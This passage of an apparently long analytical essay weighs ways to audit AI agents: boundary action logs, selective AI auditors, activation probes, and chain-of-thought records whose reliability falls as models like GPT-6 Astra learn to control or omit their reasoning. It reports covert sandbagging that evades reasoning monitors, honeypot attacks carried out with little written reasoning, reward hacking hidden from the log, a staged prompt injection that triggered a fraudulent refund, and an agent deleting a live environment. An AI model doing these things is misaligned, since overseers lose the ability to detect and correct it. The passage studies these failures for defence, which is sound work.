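Nian and colleagues support their position with three studies, all using tools they built. In the first, they scanned the code of six prominent open-source agent projects and found 617 security problems, 269 of them critical. In 64% of the 617 problems, a tool accepted unchecked input from the model. They reason that software without basic security is unlikely to produce trustworthy records.

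That is plausible, but the scan didn't measure whether anyone could audit these systems. The count may also make the case look stronger than it is. Only 134 of the findings were in the scanner's highest confidence tier, and when the team ran a later version on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, automatic sorting dismissed 615 of 680 raw findings as likely false alarms. Two of the six projects are a simulation of human behaviour and a research benchmark, neither of which would be used to manage customer records.

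The second study is more useful to a company deciding what to log. The team placed a checkpoint called Aegis between the model's decision to call a tool and the call itself. Aegis inspects the arguments, applies the rules, then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review, and writes a signed record. It blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. Over 1,000 calls in a row, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of the delays were no longer than 23.1 milliseconds. A model usually takes between one and thirty seconds to respond, so users wouldn't notice. The attack result is weak evidence of how well Aegis would stop attackers who know it is there, but the evidence that it adds little delay is strong.

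The volume of records may be a bigger problem than delay. Shaw's checkpoint, which waits until each record is on disk, could handle about 58 decisions per second for one customer organisation on a laptop. That is more than enough for an office's email agents, but perhaps not for a company running thousands of agents through a single log.

The third study covers what an auditor can do when logs are missing. Its method plants a faint statistical signal in each agent's choice of words as it writes, so that someone with the right key can later tell which agent wrote which passage. In teams of four to six agents, it attributed between 82% and 87% of tokens correctly. When the researchers removed every agent identifier, agent-level attribution fell to between 21% and 25%, against at most about 4% for other methods. The signal has to be there from the start, and it contains no information about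 approvals. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that recovering information this way can't check a policy or repair an altered record. They haven't yet audited a deployed system from incident to verdict.

Millstone and colleagues at the data company Redpanda provide evidence from outside the group. They tested agents on mock versions of two workplace systems, with and without a boundary that filtered what the agents could read and do. They counted a failure when protected data reached the agent, an exact protected value appeared in its answer, or a forbidden change went through. In the main comparison, the failure rate fell from 57.6% to 0.2% with the boundary, and the share of tasks the agents completed fell from 79.1% to 60.9%. The team could identify all these failures from the recorded traffic and the final answers, without consulting the agents' reasoning.

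### What rules written in advance leave out

All of this assumes that someone has written the rule in a form a machine can check. Garg and colleagues studied HIPAA, the health privacy law, which is in one of the more thoroughly codified areas of American law. It has 84 clauses on when an organisation may transmit medical information. They estimated that a machine could settle every condition in 17 clauses, and at least 80% of the conditions in another 24. The remaining 43 depend more heavily on human judgement, such as whether a hospital believed that a death was suspicious. Even the estimate for the easier clauses assumes that people have labelled messages correctly.

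Rules for agents may be harder to write because an agent's task changes with each request. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* concedes that enforcing a policy doesn't show that the policy captures what people wanted, and it treats deception inside the model as out of scope.

### Permitted actions for a bad purpose

An agent with permission to read order histories could read one to answer a complaint or to build a marketing profile that the customer never agreed to, and the log might be the same in both cases. Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2011) point out in *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* that people can perform exactly the same actions for different purposes, so an auditor who sees only behaviour can never be sure of the purpose.

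Defenders of action records can cite the same paper in reply. An auditor can sometimes show that no permitted purpose fits an agent's actions without identifying the actual purpose. Tschantz and colleagues imagine a doctor who sends a patient's record to his own private clinic, which only analyses X-rays. If he sent it after taking an X-ray, he may have wanted a diagnosis, but if he sent it before, the clinic had nothing to analyse and treatment can't have been the reason. Their method lists the best plans for each permitted purpose and checks whether the logged actions fit any of them. Similarly, if a log shows that an email agent opened 400 customer files to answer one complaint, an auditor has reason to investigate.

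This method works well against crude misuse. But it relies on the audited agent planning well, and agents often don't. The 400 files might be evidence of a hidden purpose or just of a clumsy search. And if an agent does only what an honest one would do, the method will find nothing.

### Subtly poor work

An agent can follow every rule and still do the job badly, by writing code with a subtle flaw or refunding a customer on weak grounds, and no approval rule will catch that. Defenders of boundary records point out that the work itself is recorded, so reviewers can test the code and read the emails, and that a flaw does the same damage whether or not the agent intended it.

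Auditors can also use records of actions to check how the agent reached its decision. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) examines whether an agent had established the necessary facts, in any order, before it took a consequential step. A refund might require proof of purchase and a delivery date. If the log contains no lookup of the delivery date, or the lookup returned nothing, the refund was unsupported, even if the agent's explanation sounds sensible. The study found that agents may retrieve relevant information and still act when the decisive piece is missing. This check would find that kind of failure, which an approval rule would miss.

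However, someone has to list the required facts for each kind of task, which is realistic for refunds but much less so for original research or software design. An auditor also can't use the check to determine whether a flaw was deliberate, which matters little for repairing the code but a great deal for deciding whether the same agent should write more.

### Harm in harmless-looking steps

Tech Policy Press' *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* describes an agent that decided to fix a problem by deleting and recreating a live computing environment, causing a thirteen-hour outage. It notes that an approval log might show that a user approved 47 operations one by one, but not what those operations led to.

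The defenders answer by writing rules about sequences and totals. The email policy is a small example, since it forbids neither reading a record nor sending an email on its own. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) surveys systems that look for patterns across many calls, enforce the order of events or follow a piece of data from one call to the next. Shaw's checkpoint keeps running counts of repeated calls and spending. If it loses access to those counts, some agents may continue, but the log marks the affected rules as "not evaluated" rather than passed.

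Such rules need someone to foresee the dangerous combination, or at least the total that should raise an alarm. There is also less evidence for them than for checks on single calls, because Millstone and colleagues left rules about timing and cumulative limits out of their evaluation. In one of their trials, every query was permitted, but the agent used the number of rows left after filtering to infer information that the filter had hidden.

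History-based rules also work only on calls the monitor observes. If the company's agent passes a customer's details to a supplier's agent, which then emails them to someone else, the company's log contains the read and the supplier's log contains the email. Each log may show full compliance on its own, with the violation visible only when someone combines them.

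## The case for combining records and reading reasoning selectively

Combining two companies' logs could show where a customer's details went, but not whether the first agent passed them on by mistake. To judge that, an auditor might want to read what the agent wrote at the time. A middle position would therefore be to always keep the boundary record, keep any reasoning a model produces, read that reasoning when something calls for it, and treat neither record as proof on its own.

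Auditors read selectively because reading everything is expensive. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) recounts that the agents that broke into Hugging Face left about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent roughly $400,000 using AI to analyse them. That may be worth paying after a major break-in, but not after every complaint about an email.

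### Why two imperfect records can beat one

Anthropic makes the basic argument for combining records when it explains why the classifier that approves Claude Code's riskier actions never sees the agent's prose. If a model keeps a bad intention out of its reasoning, the classifier can still block the resulting action, and a monitor that reads the reasoning can catch a bad intention revealed there even when the model's actions look harmless.

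How much a second monitor helps depends on how often both miss the same harmful runs. Suppose one monitor reads actions, the other reads reasoning, and each misses 20% of harmful runs. Together they miss only 4% (0.2 × 0.2) if their failures are independent, but still 20% if they fail on the same runs.

Some overlap is likely, because the same model writes the reasoning and chooses the action. If the email agent mistakes the recipient for the account holder, it will write sensible reasoning and send a normal-looking email. A model trying to hide something could also shape both its reasoning and its actions. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) collects what developers have reported about models' ability to control their chain of thought. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could do this substantially better than earlier models. Anthropic found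 a slight increase for Claude Mythos 5.1, and Google found none for Gemini 4 Argon after allowing for length. Davies and Bearman point out that a model with this ability won't necessarily use it.

The monitor can be another source of overlap. If one AI model reads both records, a plausible excuse in the reasoning can change how it judges the action. Davies and Bearman say this can happen even when the agent isn't trying to deceive anyone. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue.

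Anthropic seems to have run into this problem. When it also gave its classifier the agent's messages and the tool results, performance fell on a set of real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions. Anthropic suspects that the agent's framing biased the classifier, but it added both kinds of record at once, so we can't tell which caused the drop. As a precaution, one monitor could judge the actions and another could read the reasoning, with a person reviewing any disagreements.

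### Deciding what deserves a closer look

Selective auditing needs a first step that takes little compute. Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit them inside the project folder without review. Most other actions go through a fast yes-or-no filter, and only the actions it would block get a slower review. On 10,000 real tool calls, Anthropic found that the slower review cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. But it also raised the share of dangerous actions let through, in 52 real cases, from 6.6% to 17%.

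People reviewing every request might do much worse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which one permission request per session contained a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, and the automated system caught 89%.

*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, October 2026) describes a system with much more to read in the second step. Software logs the agent's actions, reasoning and exchanges with outside resources, and stores the log where the agent can't reach it. The system then checks each action against fixed rules before it happens. Some rules cover a single action, such as a shell command containing certain words. Others cover a sequence, such as sensitive data entering the agent's context before an outbound transfer.

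When a rule matches, an AI auditor reads the agent's most recent records, including its reasoning, and labels the action benign, suspicious or malicious. One malicious verdict or three suspicious ones stop the agent. The same model writes the rules and its own auditing instructions in advance, and revises them after seeing which harmful runs they missed and which harmless runs they flagged.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on recorded runs of workplace tasks. The final test had 81 unsafe and 68 safe runs, all on tasks not used to write the rules.

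| What the AI auditor checked | Unsafe runs caught | Safe runs flagged | Audits per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Actions chosen by the starting rule | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Actions chosen by the revised rules | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The revised rules cut the number of tokens by more than two-thirds and halved the false alarms, but missed some harmful runs. The starting rule sent far more actions to the auditor but caught half as many unsafe runs, so much of the improvement probably came from better instructions to the auditor. Auditing every action caught ten unsafe runs that the selective system missed. In five of them, the rules had skipped the important action. Two of the skipped actions were browser clicks that the log identified only by number, so no rule could have detected what the agent was clicking.

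The detection rate also needs a correction because Zhang and colleagues counted refusals as detections. The auditor was Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Anthropic's safety filters sometimes blocked it from processing a record with harmful content. Of the selective system's 59 detections, 14 rest on these refusals alone. Without them, the rate could be as low as 55.6%. One refusal came from a task that asked for screenshots to be taken "silently", and deleting that word was enough to get an answer. A refusal doesn't show an auditor what the agent did wrong, though it may be a sensible reason to stop the agent.

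The team also simulated two multi-agent systems, one in which an attacker tried to obtain a secret key and one in which a compromised agent tried to destroy a data store. The auditing system flagged all 20 attacks before the harm occurred and none of the 20 harmless runs, using over 80% fewer tokens than full auditing. The results are encouraging, but the tests were small and the team designed them.

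A more basic problem is that nobody reads an agent's reasoning, however incriminating, unless one of its actions matches a rule. Yet half of the argument for combining the two records was that reasoning can reveal a problem when the actions look harmless. A company could narrow this gap by also reading a random sample of runs, or by running a check that takes little compute on all the reasoning.

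The triggers must also suit the agent. *CURA* (2026), a study of alarms for agents that operate computers, found that outward behaviour predicted failure better than the agents' own reports did. But the useful signs differed between the two systems studied. One got stuck repeating its steps, while the other's runs looked clean but it produced more text on the tasks it later misreported.

### Auditing when an action is about to take effect

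The other October design, *Blocking at the Boundary* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026), calls the auditor whenever an action could have lasting or outside effects, instead of using keyword rules. This includes any action that changes another system, sends information out, alters something that outlasts the run or delivers a final result. The auditor reads the run so far and either passes or blocks the action.

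They test this on prompt injections that work in stages. In one case, an agent was reconciling a shop's refunds. The response to a legitimate refund included a planted note claiming that an earlier refund, for a different order, had never arrived. The agent checked the order, amount and payee against genuine records, accepted the claim and paid another $3,612.59. Its final report was otherwise complete and listed the payment as a correction.

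No step here is obviously an attack, so the auditor splits the pending action into parts, such as the recipient, the amount and the justification, and checks where each part came from. Agents routinely copy amounts from tool responses, but a justification for a new payment that comes from a tool response is more worrying, especially if the shop's own payment record lists the order as refunded.

The method blocks an action only if text that an attacker could have planted materially changed it in a way the user's task doesn't support. The text must also either have steered the agent without the authority to do so or conflict with other evidence. Ordinary code checks that the passages the auditor quotes are in the record.

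Liu and colleagues collected 479 successful attacks on Claude Code and Codex and paired each with a clean run of the same task. The pairs contained 3,112 pending actions, of which an ideal auditor would block 1,140. With Claude Sonnet 5 as the auditor, the method caught 86% of the actions it should have blocked. It wrongly blocked 6.0% of the other actions in Claude Code and 7.7% in Codex. With GPT-5.5, the method was less consistent. It caught 89% in Claude Code but wrongly blocked 22% of the other actions, and in Codex it caught 68% and wrongly blocked 14%.

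ARGUS, the best competing method with Sonnet 5, caught only 44% to 47%, partly because it can't judge final messages. On tool calls alone, ARGUS caught 75% to 78%, compared with about 87% for the new method, and ARGUS wrongly blocked far more. The new method did worst on code review, where it caught 33% to 78%, depending on the agent and the auditor. It also uses a lot of tokens, around 64,000 to 71,000 for each action it judges.

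Liu and colleagues' auditor saw the messages the agent sent but not its chain of thought, which they excluded because agent software records it inconsistently. Zhang and colleagues' auditor had access to the chain of thought throughout. Neither group compared audits with and without the reasoning, so their tests support auditing selectively but don't show how much the reasoning contributed.

The 86% figure shows how much an auditor can do without the chain of thought when the attack comes from outside. The planted text has to enter the run somewhere, so the record contains it. If an agent does something harmful without outside prompting, there is no planted text to trace the action to, so the method will usually miss it.

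### When the text and the actions both look clean

Some researchers would also examine a model's activations, because a capable model's written reasoning and actions might both look innocent while its activations indicate otherwise. Henry argues that a model can defeat a test by behaving differently when watched, but that this wouldn't obviously fool someone reading what the model computes.

Some evidence suggests that activations can contain information a model leaves out of its text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. Leaving out too much makes the reconstruction worse, so training favours informative descriptions. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the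 method revealed cases in which Claude had apparently recognised that it was being tested but hadn't said so. The researchers supported these findings with other methods.

A simpler tool is a probe, a small classifier trained on activations. Researchers record a model's activations at many moments, label each moment with the right answer to some question, and fit a weight to each number in the activations. To judge a new moment, the probe multiplies each number by its weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability. This takes little extra compute because the model has already computed the activations.

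*Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, May 2026) tried this on agents' decisions to use tools, with two downloadable models, GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B. Just before each step, one probe predicted whether the step needed a tool, and another predicted whether the tool call would be low, medium or high risk. The probes used features that were extracted from the models' activations and that people could inspect and label. Probes on the raw activations were more accurate on the main test but harder to interpret.

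On new examples from the same dataset, the first probe was right 75.3% of the time for GPT-OSS and 71.4% for Gemma. About half the steps needed a tool, so guessing would score around 50%. In a replay with GPT-OSS, the probe flagged about three-quarters of the steps where the model should have called a tool and didn't. On a different benchmark, without retraining, it was right on 87.7% of steps for GPT-OSS and 77.7% for Gemma.

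The risk probe was only slightly more accurate than labeling every call low-risk. It scored 90.3% for GPT-OSS and 88.5% for Gemma, but most calls were low-risk, so that baseline would have scored 88.8% and 86.7%. The probe was still useful, as it identified 49 of 69 high-risk calls for GPT-OSS and 61 of 89 for Gemma, but it missed almost a third of the calls that matter most. It also transferred less well to the other benchmark.

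Tatsat and Shater then deleted the features that mattered most to the first probe. Deleting ten changed its answer on 4 of 10 steps for GPT-OSS, but deleting 200 changed it on only 1 of 10 for Gemma. This helps show what the probe relies on but, as they acknowledge, not what causes the model to call a tool. Some of the top features have labels such as "numbers and numerical data" and "legal and formal language", so the probe may be partly detecting the conversation's topic, which an auditor could get from the text.

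An audit can't yet rest on evidence like this. It is much easier to tell whether a step needs a tool than whether an agent is deceiving someone, and researchers seldom have reliable labels for deception. Interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind conceded in December 2025, in a passage Henry quotes, that most of their field's methods work poorly on the behaviours that now matter most, including those of agents. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) is closer to what an auditor wants, since it reports probes that detect agents gaming their measure of success, but Goodfire sells interpretability tools and so has an interest in the result.

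Access is another obstacle, because activations are costly to store and an outside auditor can't recompute them without the model. In the Hugging Face case, METR couldn't query the main model involved.

Probes are more useful for deciding where to look. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a monitoring system for the company's internal use that starts with activation probes, followed by an AI reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response. A false alarm from a probe therefore leads to little more than a second look. Probes can also prompt someone to read the reasoning when the actions look harmless, which the rules in Zhang and colleagues' system might never do.

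### Whether "use everything" is a standard

The main objection to the middle position is that it doesn't specify what an audit requires, so it gives companies little help in deciding what to log. If companies need to keep reasoning only where it exists, a company whose model writes none complies automatically. When an audit is inconclusive, someone can always say that the auditors should have collected one more kind of evidence.

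The best reply is to start from the claim being checked. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside AI developers and test specific claims about their monitors. One claim is that the monitors cover every internal deployment. An evaluator could check this without reading any reasoning, by comparing a list of running agents with a list of monitored ones. Another claim is that the monitors would detect a rogue deployment. Checking this would require tests with staged misbehaviour. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind similarly says it may share raw reasoning with outsiders when this is proportionate to a specific assurance objective.

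In the email case, auditors need the approval record to check the approval rule, and the reasoning is optional. If the company also claims that the agent wouldn't disclose medical records, the company needs fresh tests, and the agent's reasoning in those tests would help explain the results. The evidence required should also depend on the stakes. For an agent that can move large sums of money, a regulator or customer could insist that the company keep all the reasoning and have a separate monitor read it. If the model writes no readable reasoning, the company might have to give the agent fewer permissions.

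Requirements of this kind can also change as the evidence changes. Davies and Bearman want developers to report how much better a monitor performs when it sees an agent's reasoning than when it sees only the actions. If the difference shrinks, they say, preserving the reasoning should become less of a priority. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published some version of this comparison, but they use different tasks and measures, so the results are hard to compare.

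Someone still has to decide which agents are high-stakes. One reasonable test is whether people can find and undo an agent's mistakes. For example, Anthropic lets edits inside a project folder skip review, partly because people can check them later in the version history. But a company saves money whenever it rates one of its own agents as low-stakes, so an outside evaluator would need to check the ratings as well as the logs.

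## Does written reasoning show what the model is doing?

An outside evaluator reading an agent's log has to decide how far to believe what the agent wrote. People who want the reasoning kept expect it to reveal something true about how the agent came to act. Pan, who calls it a story, expects much less. They disagree about what researchers call faithfulness, the degree to which the written reasoning reflects the computation that produced the answer or action. Nobody can yet read that computation in full, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly. They change something that ought to affect the model's answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it.

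### Planting a hint

In the usual test, a researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question and notes the answer, say B. The researcher then asks the same question with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor favours C. If the model now consistently answers C over repeated trials, the hint almost certainly caused the change. The researcher then reads the model's written reasoning for the new answer, which counts as faithful if it mentions the hint and unfaithful if it justifies C from the subject matter alone.

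The test works only on questions where the hint changes the answer, and it checks for one omission at a time. It can show that the reasoning left out something important, but not that the reasoning is complete.

The best-known results date from 2025, when Anthropic's researchers reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in about 39%. Both models are now several generations old, so the percentages are out of date, but developers still use the experimental design.

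OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, includes tests of this kind. In one set of health questions, the planted material shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning contained a rationale that looked independent of that material. This happened even when Astra's reasoning was as long as that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet Astra's final answers cited the planted material more often than Sol's did. An auditor who read only Astra's reasoning could have missed an influence that was visible in its final answers.

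Other omissions in the same tests came from how the reasoning was worded. When Astra worked around a rule in a coding task, it often described the workaround in its reasoning as ordinary code cleanup, while Sol more often wrote explicitly that it was bypassing the constraint. OpenAI doesn't take this as proof of deliberate concealment, and it may not be. But someone searching the logs for words like "bypass" would find fewer matches in Astra's.

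### Why a wrong explanation can still be useful

Suppose the email agent writes, "The customer wants a full summary, so I'll include her address," but the real cause is an instruction that an attacker planted in her record. The agent gives the wrong reason but correctly reports that it will include the address. A monitor needs only the stated action to decide whether to hold the email, but an investigator looking for the cause might waste a day on the false reason.

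The OpenAI paper *Monitoring Monitorability* argues that every partial view of an agent, such as a sample of its actions or the activations at one layer, leaves something out. It also argues that for most practical purposes nobody needs to establish that the written reasoning is faithful, as long as an observer can use it to identify particular things about the model's actions, such as whether they will cause harm.

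This is a good reason to keep the logs despite the hint experiments, but it applies to fewer questions than it may seem to. A company can use unfaithful text to tell whether its agent is about to leak an address. Faithfulness still matters, though, if the company wants to know *why* the agent leaked it, because that is a question about the model's computation.

Even monitoring requires the written reasoning to contain evidence of misbehavior when the model misbehaves. A model could leave out this evidence by controlling what it writes, or by reasoning without writing anything down. In 2026, OpenAI and UK AISI measured both abilities and found that they had risen quickly.

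### Whether a model can control its reasoning text

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported a test of the first ability. Each of the test's more than 13,000 tasks pairs a problem from an established benchmark with an instruction about how the model writes its reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters, avoiding certain words that the problem naturally calls for, or adding a given word to every sentence. The score is the share of reasoning texts that follow the instruction.

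OpenAI ran this test on 13 models, and the scores ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. Models often noticed in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction but kept breaking it. Telling them that someone was monitoring their reasoning raised the scores only slightly. Larger models had somewhat more control, but control fell with longer reasoning and with reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. In one small open model, that stage cut the score by more than a factor of ten.

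Writing in lowercase is very different from hiding a plan. OpenAI proposed the test as an early warning and acknowledged that it might overestimate or underestimate the kind of control that matters.

The warning came within six months. Long reasoning is harder to control, so OpenAI compared models on reasoning of similar length, between 750 and 1,250 tokens. GPT-5.5 followed the instruction about what its reasoning should contain in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9%. In one example, the models had to identify the official known as the "masked man on the white horse" while thinking about anything else. GPT-5.5 and Sol named their candidate in their reasoning. Astra gave the right answer after writing only about sunlight crossing a wooden desk.

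UK AISI ran its own version before release and found that Astra obeyed in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol. Control again fell considerably over longer stretches of reasoning.

The rise isn't uniform across developers. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of short posts on LessWrong, points out that Google's older Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control over its reasoning than any current model. Nobody noticed when Google released the model because the test didn't exist yet. Google's finding of no increase in Gemini 4 Argon is therefore less reassuring, since Gemini models already had more control than OpenAI's.

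### From control to concealment

A model that can write about sunlight on request won't necessarily hide misconduct. In OpenAI's alignment tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions. To find out what Astra could conceal, OpenAI mostly had to instruct it to misbehave.

In one experiment, OpenAI gave Astra a honeypot, a decoy target used to test whether a model will attack it. Astra rarely attacked it unprompted, so OpenAI told it to. A monitor that read only Astra's reasoning caught every successful attack. In another condition, OpenAI added a message telling Astra that such a monitor was watching and could not see its tool calls, but didn't ask it to hide anything. Astra wrote much less reasoning, and the monitor caught substantially fewer attacks. Some successful attacks at the highest reasoning settings had no written reasoning.

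OpenAI also tested sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test, by telling Astra and Sol to underperform on 400 multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge. Mentioning the monitor made no clear difference this time. But when OpenAI also told the models to evade detection, a monitor reading their reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions Astra deliberately got wrong, compared with nearly 100% for Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if Astra tried to sandbag covertly.

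Astra did much worse at hiding reasoning that it needed. OpenAI asked it to secretly solve mathematics problems while working on software. The researchers chose problems that took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve, so it couldn't solve them without writing out its reasoning. Astra could solve some of them, but a monitor looking for irrelevant mathematics in the full record caught it every time. OpenAI infers that Astra can't yet disguise necessary reasoning as ordinary text about something else, and that the risk may therefore be largely limited to harms that require no written reasoning.

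*Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the system card, objects to that inference. A revolutionary who knows that the secret police will read his notebook can still use it for train times and the price of eggs. Similarly, a model could write down the innocent parts of a plan and leave out the purpose. The objection seems right. The mathematics test used a task that was obviously out of place and a monitor that knew what to look for, but the steps towards a real theft of customer data would mostly look like customer service. OpenAI's result does show that Astra can't hide a long computation whose content gives it away, but many harmful plans don't contain one.

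### Reasoning without written working

The case for keeping logs of an agent's reasoning rests partly on the argument by Korbak and colleagues that hard tasks force a model to write out its working. Researchers can measure how hard a task has to be before that happens. They give a model problems that require an immediate numerical answer, so it can't put its working in the answer or a tool call. The model's time horizon without a chain of thought is the time a strong student would need to solve problems that the model gets right half the time.

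In tests before Astra's release, UK AISI estimated this horizon at 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol on competition mathematics. It warned that Astra's estimate might be too high if some of the problems were in its training data. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* used a broader set of tasks and gave a similar estimate, probably 15 to 40 minutes, though Astra did so well that the tasks could barely measure its horizon. The same researchers had earlier used data up to April 2026 to forecast a horizon above 7 minutes by 2028 and one of 30 minutes by the end of the decade, but Astra reached about 30 minutes in September 2026.

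Taylor and colleagues published UK AISI's fuller findings in December, and wrote that some of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening faster than they had expected. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on those findings, says that Astra, without writing down any working, solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best among tested models was about 6 minutes.

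Forty minutes of competition mathematics isn't directly comparable to forty minutes of office work, which depends more on facts the agent has to look up. But a person needs far less than forty minutes, and little multi-step deduction, to read a customer's record and decide what to put in an email, so an agent such as Astra could do it without writing anything first.

### Why the abilities are rising

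In a study published in November 2026 on what drives the two abilities, OpenAI linked reasoning without written working to lower perplexity in the base model, the model before later training shapes its behaviour. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower values mean better prediction. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the actual i-th token, its perplexity over N tokens is exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ). A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing blindly among four options.

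Developers have always tried to lower perplexity, because the first stage of training is meant to make models predict text well. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) assembled evidence that as perplexity improves, models consistently get better at reasoning without writing it down, and asked all the leading developers to publish the relationship for their own models. If this is right, a company can end up with an agent whose reasoning is harder to read just by training a better one, without trying to hide anything.

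The November study found that reinforcement learning and training on text generated by other models can both increase a model's control over its reasoning text. OpenAI also found that Astra's control rose during reinforcement learning. These findings seem to conflict with the March result, in which reinforcement learning reduced control. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) offers part of an explanation. Earlier work had found that reasoning becomes more monitorable early in reinforcement learning, as a side effect. The paper tested this across several model families and kinds of task and found that the effect depends heavily on the training data, especially its diversity. So a developer can't assume that a training stage that left one model's reasoning readable will do the same for the next model.

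OpenAI's study measured these two abilities as stand-ins for monitorability. It called them imperfect, but concluded that together they indicate that scaling will make models harder to monitor through their reasoning.

### What is known about Astra's architecture

Another possible cause is a change in design. The Information's September report, which Marcus and Constantin discussed, identified the technique as recurrent depth, or looping. A looped model passes the same text through its layers more than once before it writes the next token. In the earlier example of a model with 100 layers, one extra pass would raise the limit from about 100 sequential steps to about 200, and the added steps would not produce any text.

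Public statements don't settle whether Astra does this. According to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable*, OpenAI disputes the report but says that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, which it says was unintentional. TNW (2026) noted that the company had not confirmed claims that it deliberately limited what people could see to improve performance. *Astra is hard to monitor* treats a small amount of looping as something OpenAI accepts. The clearest statement it quotes covers only the depth of computation, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says is "within a factor of two of GPT-4" for the company's current leading models, including Astra.

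That statement rules out the most alarming case, in which a model reasons at great length in its activations and writes almost nothing down. The model may still loop a little, or not at all.

OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that architecture doesn't explain Astra's greater control over its text, and one of its researchers, Tomek Korbak, attributed the whole fall in monitorability to a jump in intelligence. *Astra is hard to monitor* doubts this explanation, because its author would have expected general progress to bring the unwritten horizon to between 5 and 9 minutes, not 30. The author suspects that something else changed. OpenAI's November study is consistent with that suspicion, since it found that some architectural changes improve reasoning without written working.

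OpenAI's explanation is worse for auditors. A developer can reverse a design choice, or a regulator could discourage it, but if the cause is simply that the model is more capable, every developer's agents will change in the same way.

### When training penalises the text

Developers can also damage the evidence by accident. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng quotes, describes a small training run separate from any released model. Google penalised the model for reward hacking (taking shortcuts to a good score) but mistakenly applied the penalty to its written reasoning too. The model could therefore avoid some of the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less.

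Over the run, the model used words related to hacking 61% less often, while the features of its solutions that suggest hacking rose by 26%. The share of hacks that its reasoning never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty on the text caused the drop in mentions.

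A rough calculation shows how misleading the log became. Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts in some period at the start, 112 of them silently. If the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, as the signs of them did, the model would have taken 1,260 at the end, about 459 of them silently. Silent shortcuts would have quadrupled, while an auditor who counted suspicious words would have reported that the problem had shrunk by more than half.

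*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this run as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

An audit can create the same pressure without changing the training code. Suppose a regulator ranks companies by how few incriminating passages their agents' logs contain. A company choosing between two versions of its agent would then have a reason to deploy the one with the cleaner logs. After a few rounds of this, it may have selected, even without intending to, for an agent that doesn't write about its misconduct. An agent that takes shortcuts and writes about them is worse than an honest agent, but considerably easier to supervise than one that takes the same shortcuts without mentioning them.

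The damage depends on the amount and kind of pressure. OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded reasoning during some training runs for models it released, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear loss of monitorability, though it couldn't exclude effects that are hard to measure. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, a reviewer for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the disclosure would otherwise have raised.

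*Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* tries to predict which rewards make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. Rewarding text that also helps the model reach the right result can reinforce useful and transparent reasoning. The researchers trained models on pairs of rewards in two settings, planting a backdoor in code and tracking a series of coin flips, and their classification of the rewards predicted the effect on monitorability. Google's run fits this account. Shortcuts still raised the reward and describing them lowered it, so the model learned to leave out the descriptions.

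A better audit would therefore measure how often an agent's reasoning reveals its misbehavior, rather than how clean the reasoning looks. Testers can do this with staged tasks in which they know from other evidence that the agent misbehaved. Developers would improve their scores by keeping their agents candid, and if a score fell, auditors would have reason to put less weight on the logs.

### What an incriminating log and a clean log are worth

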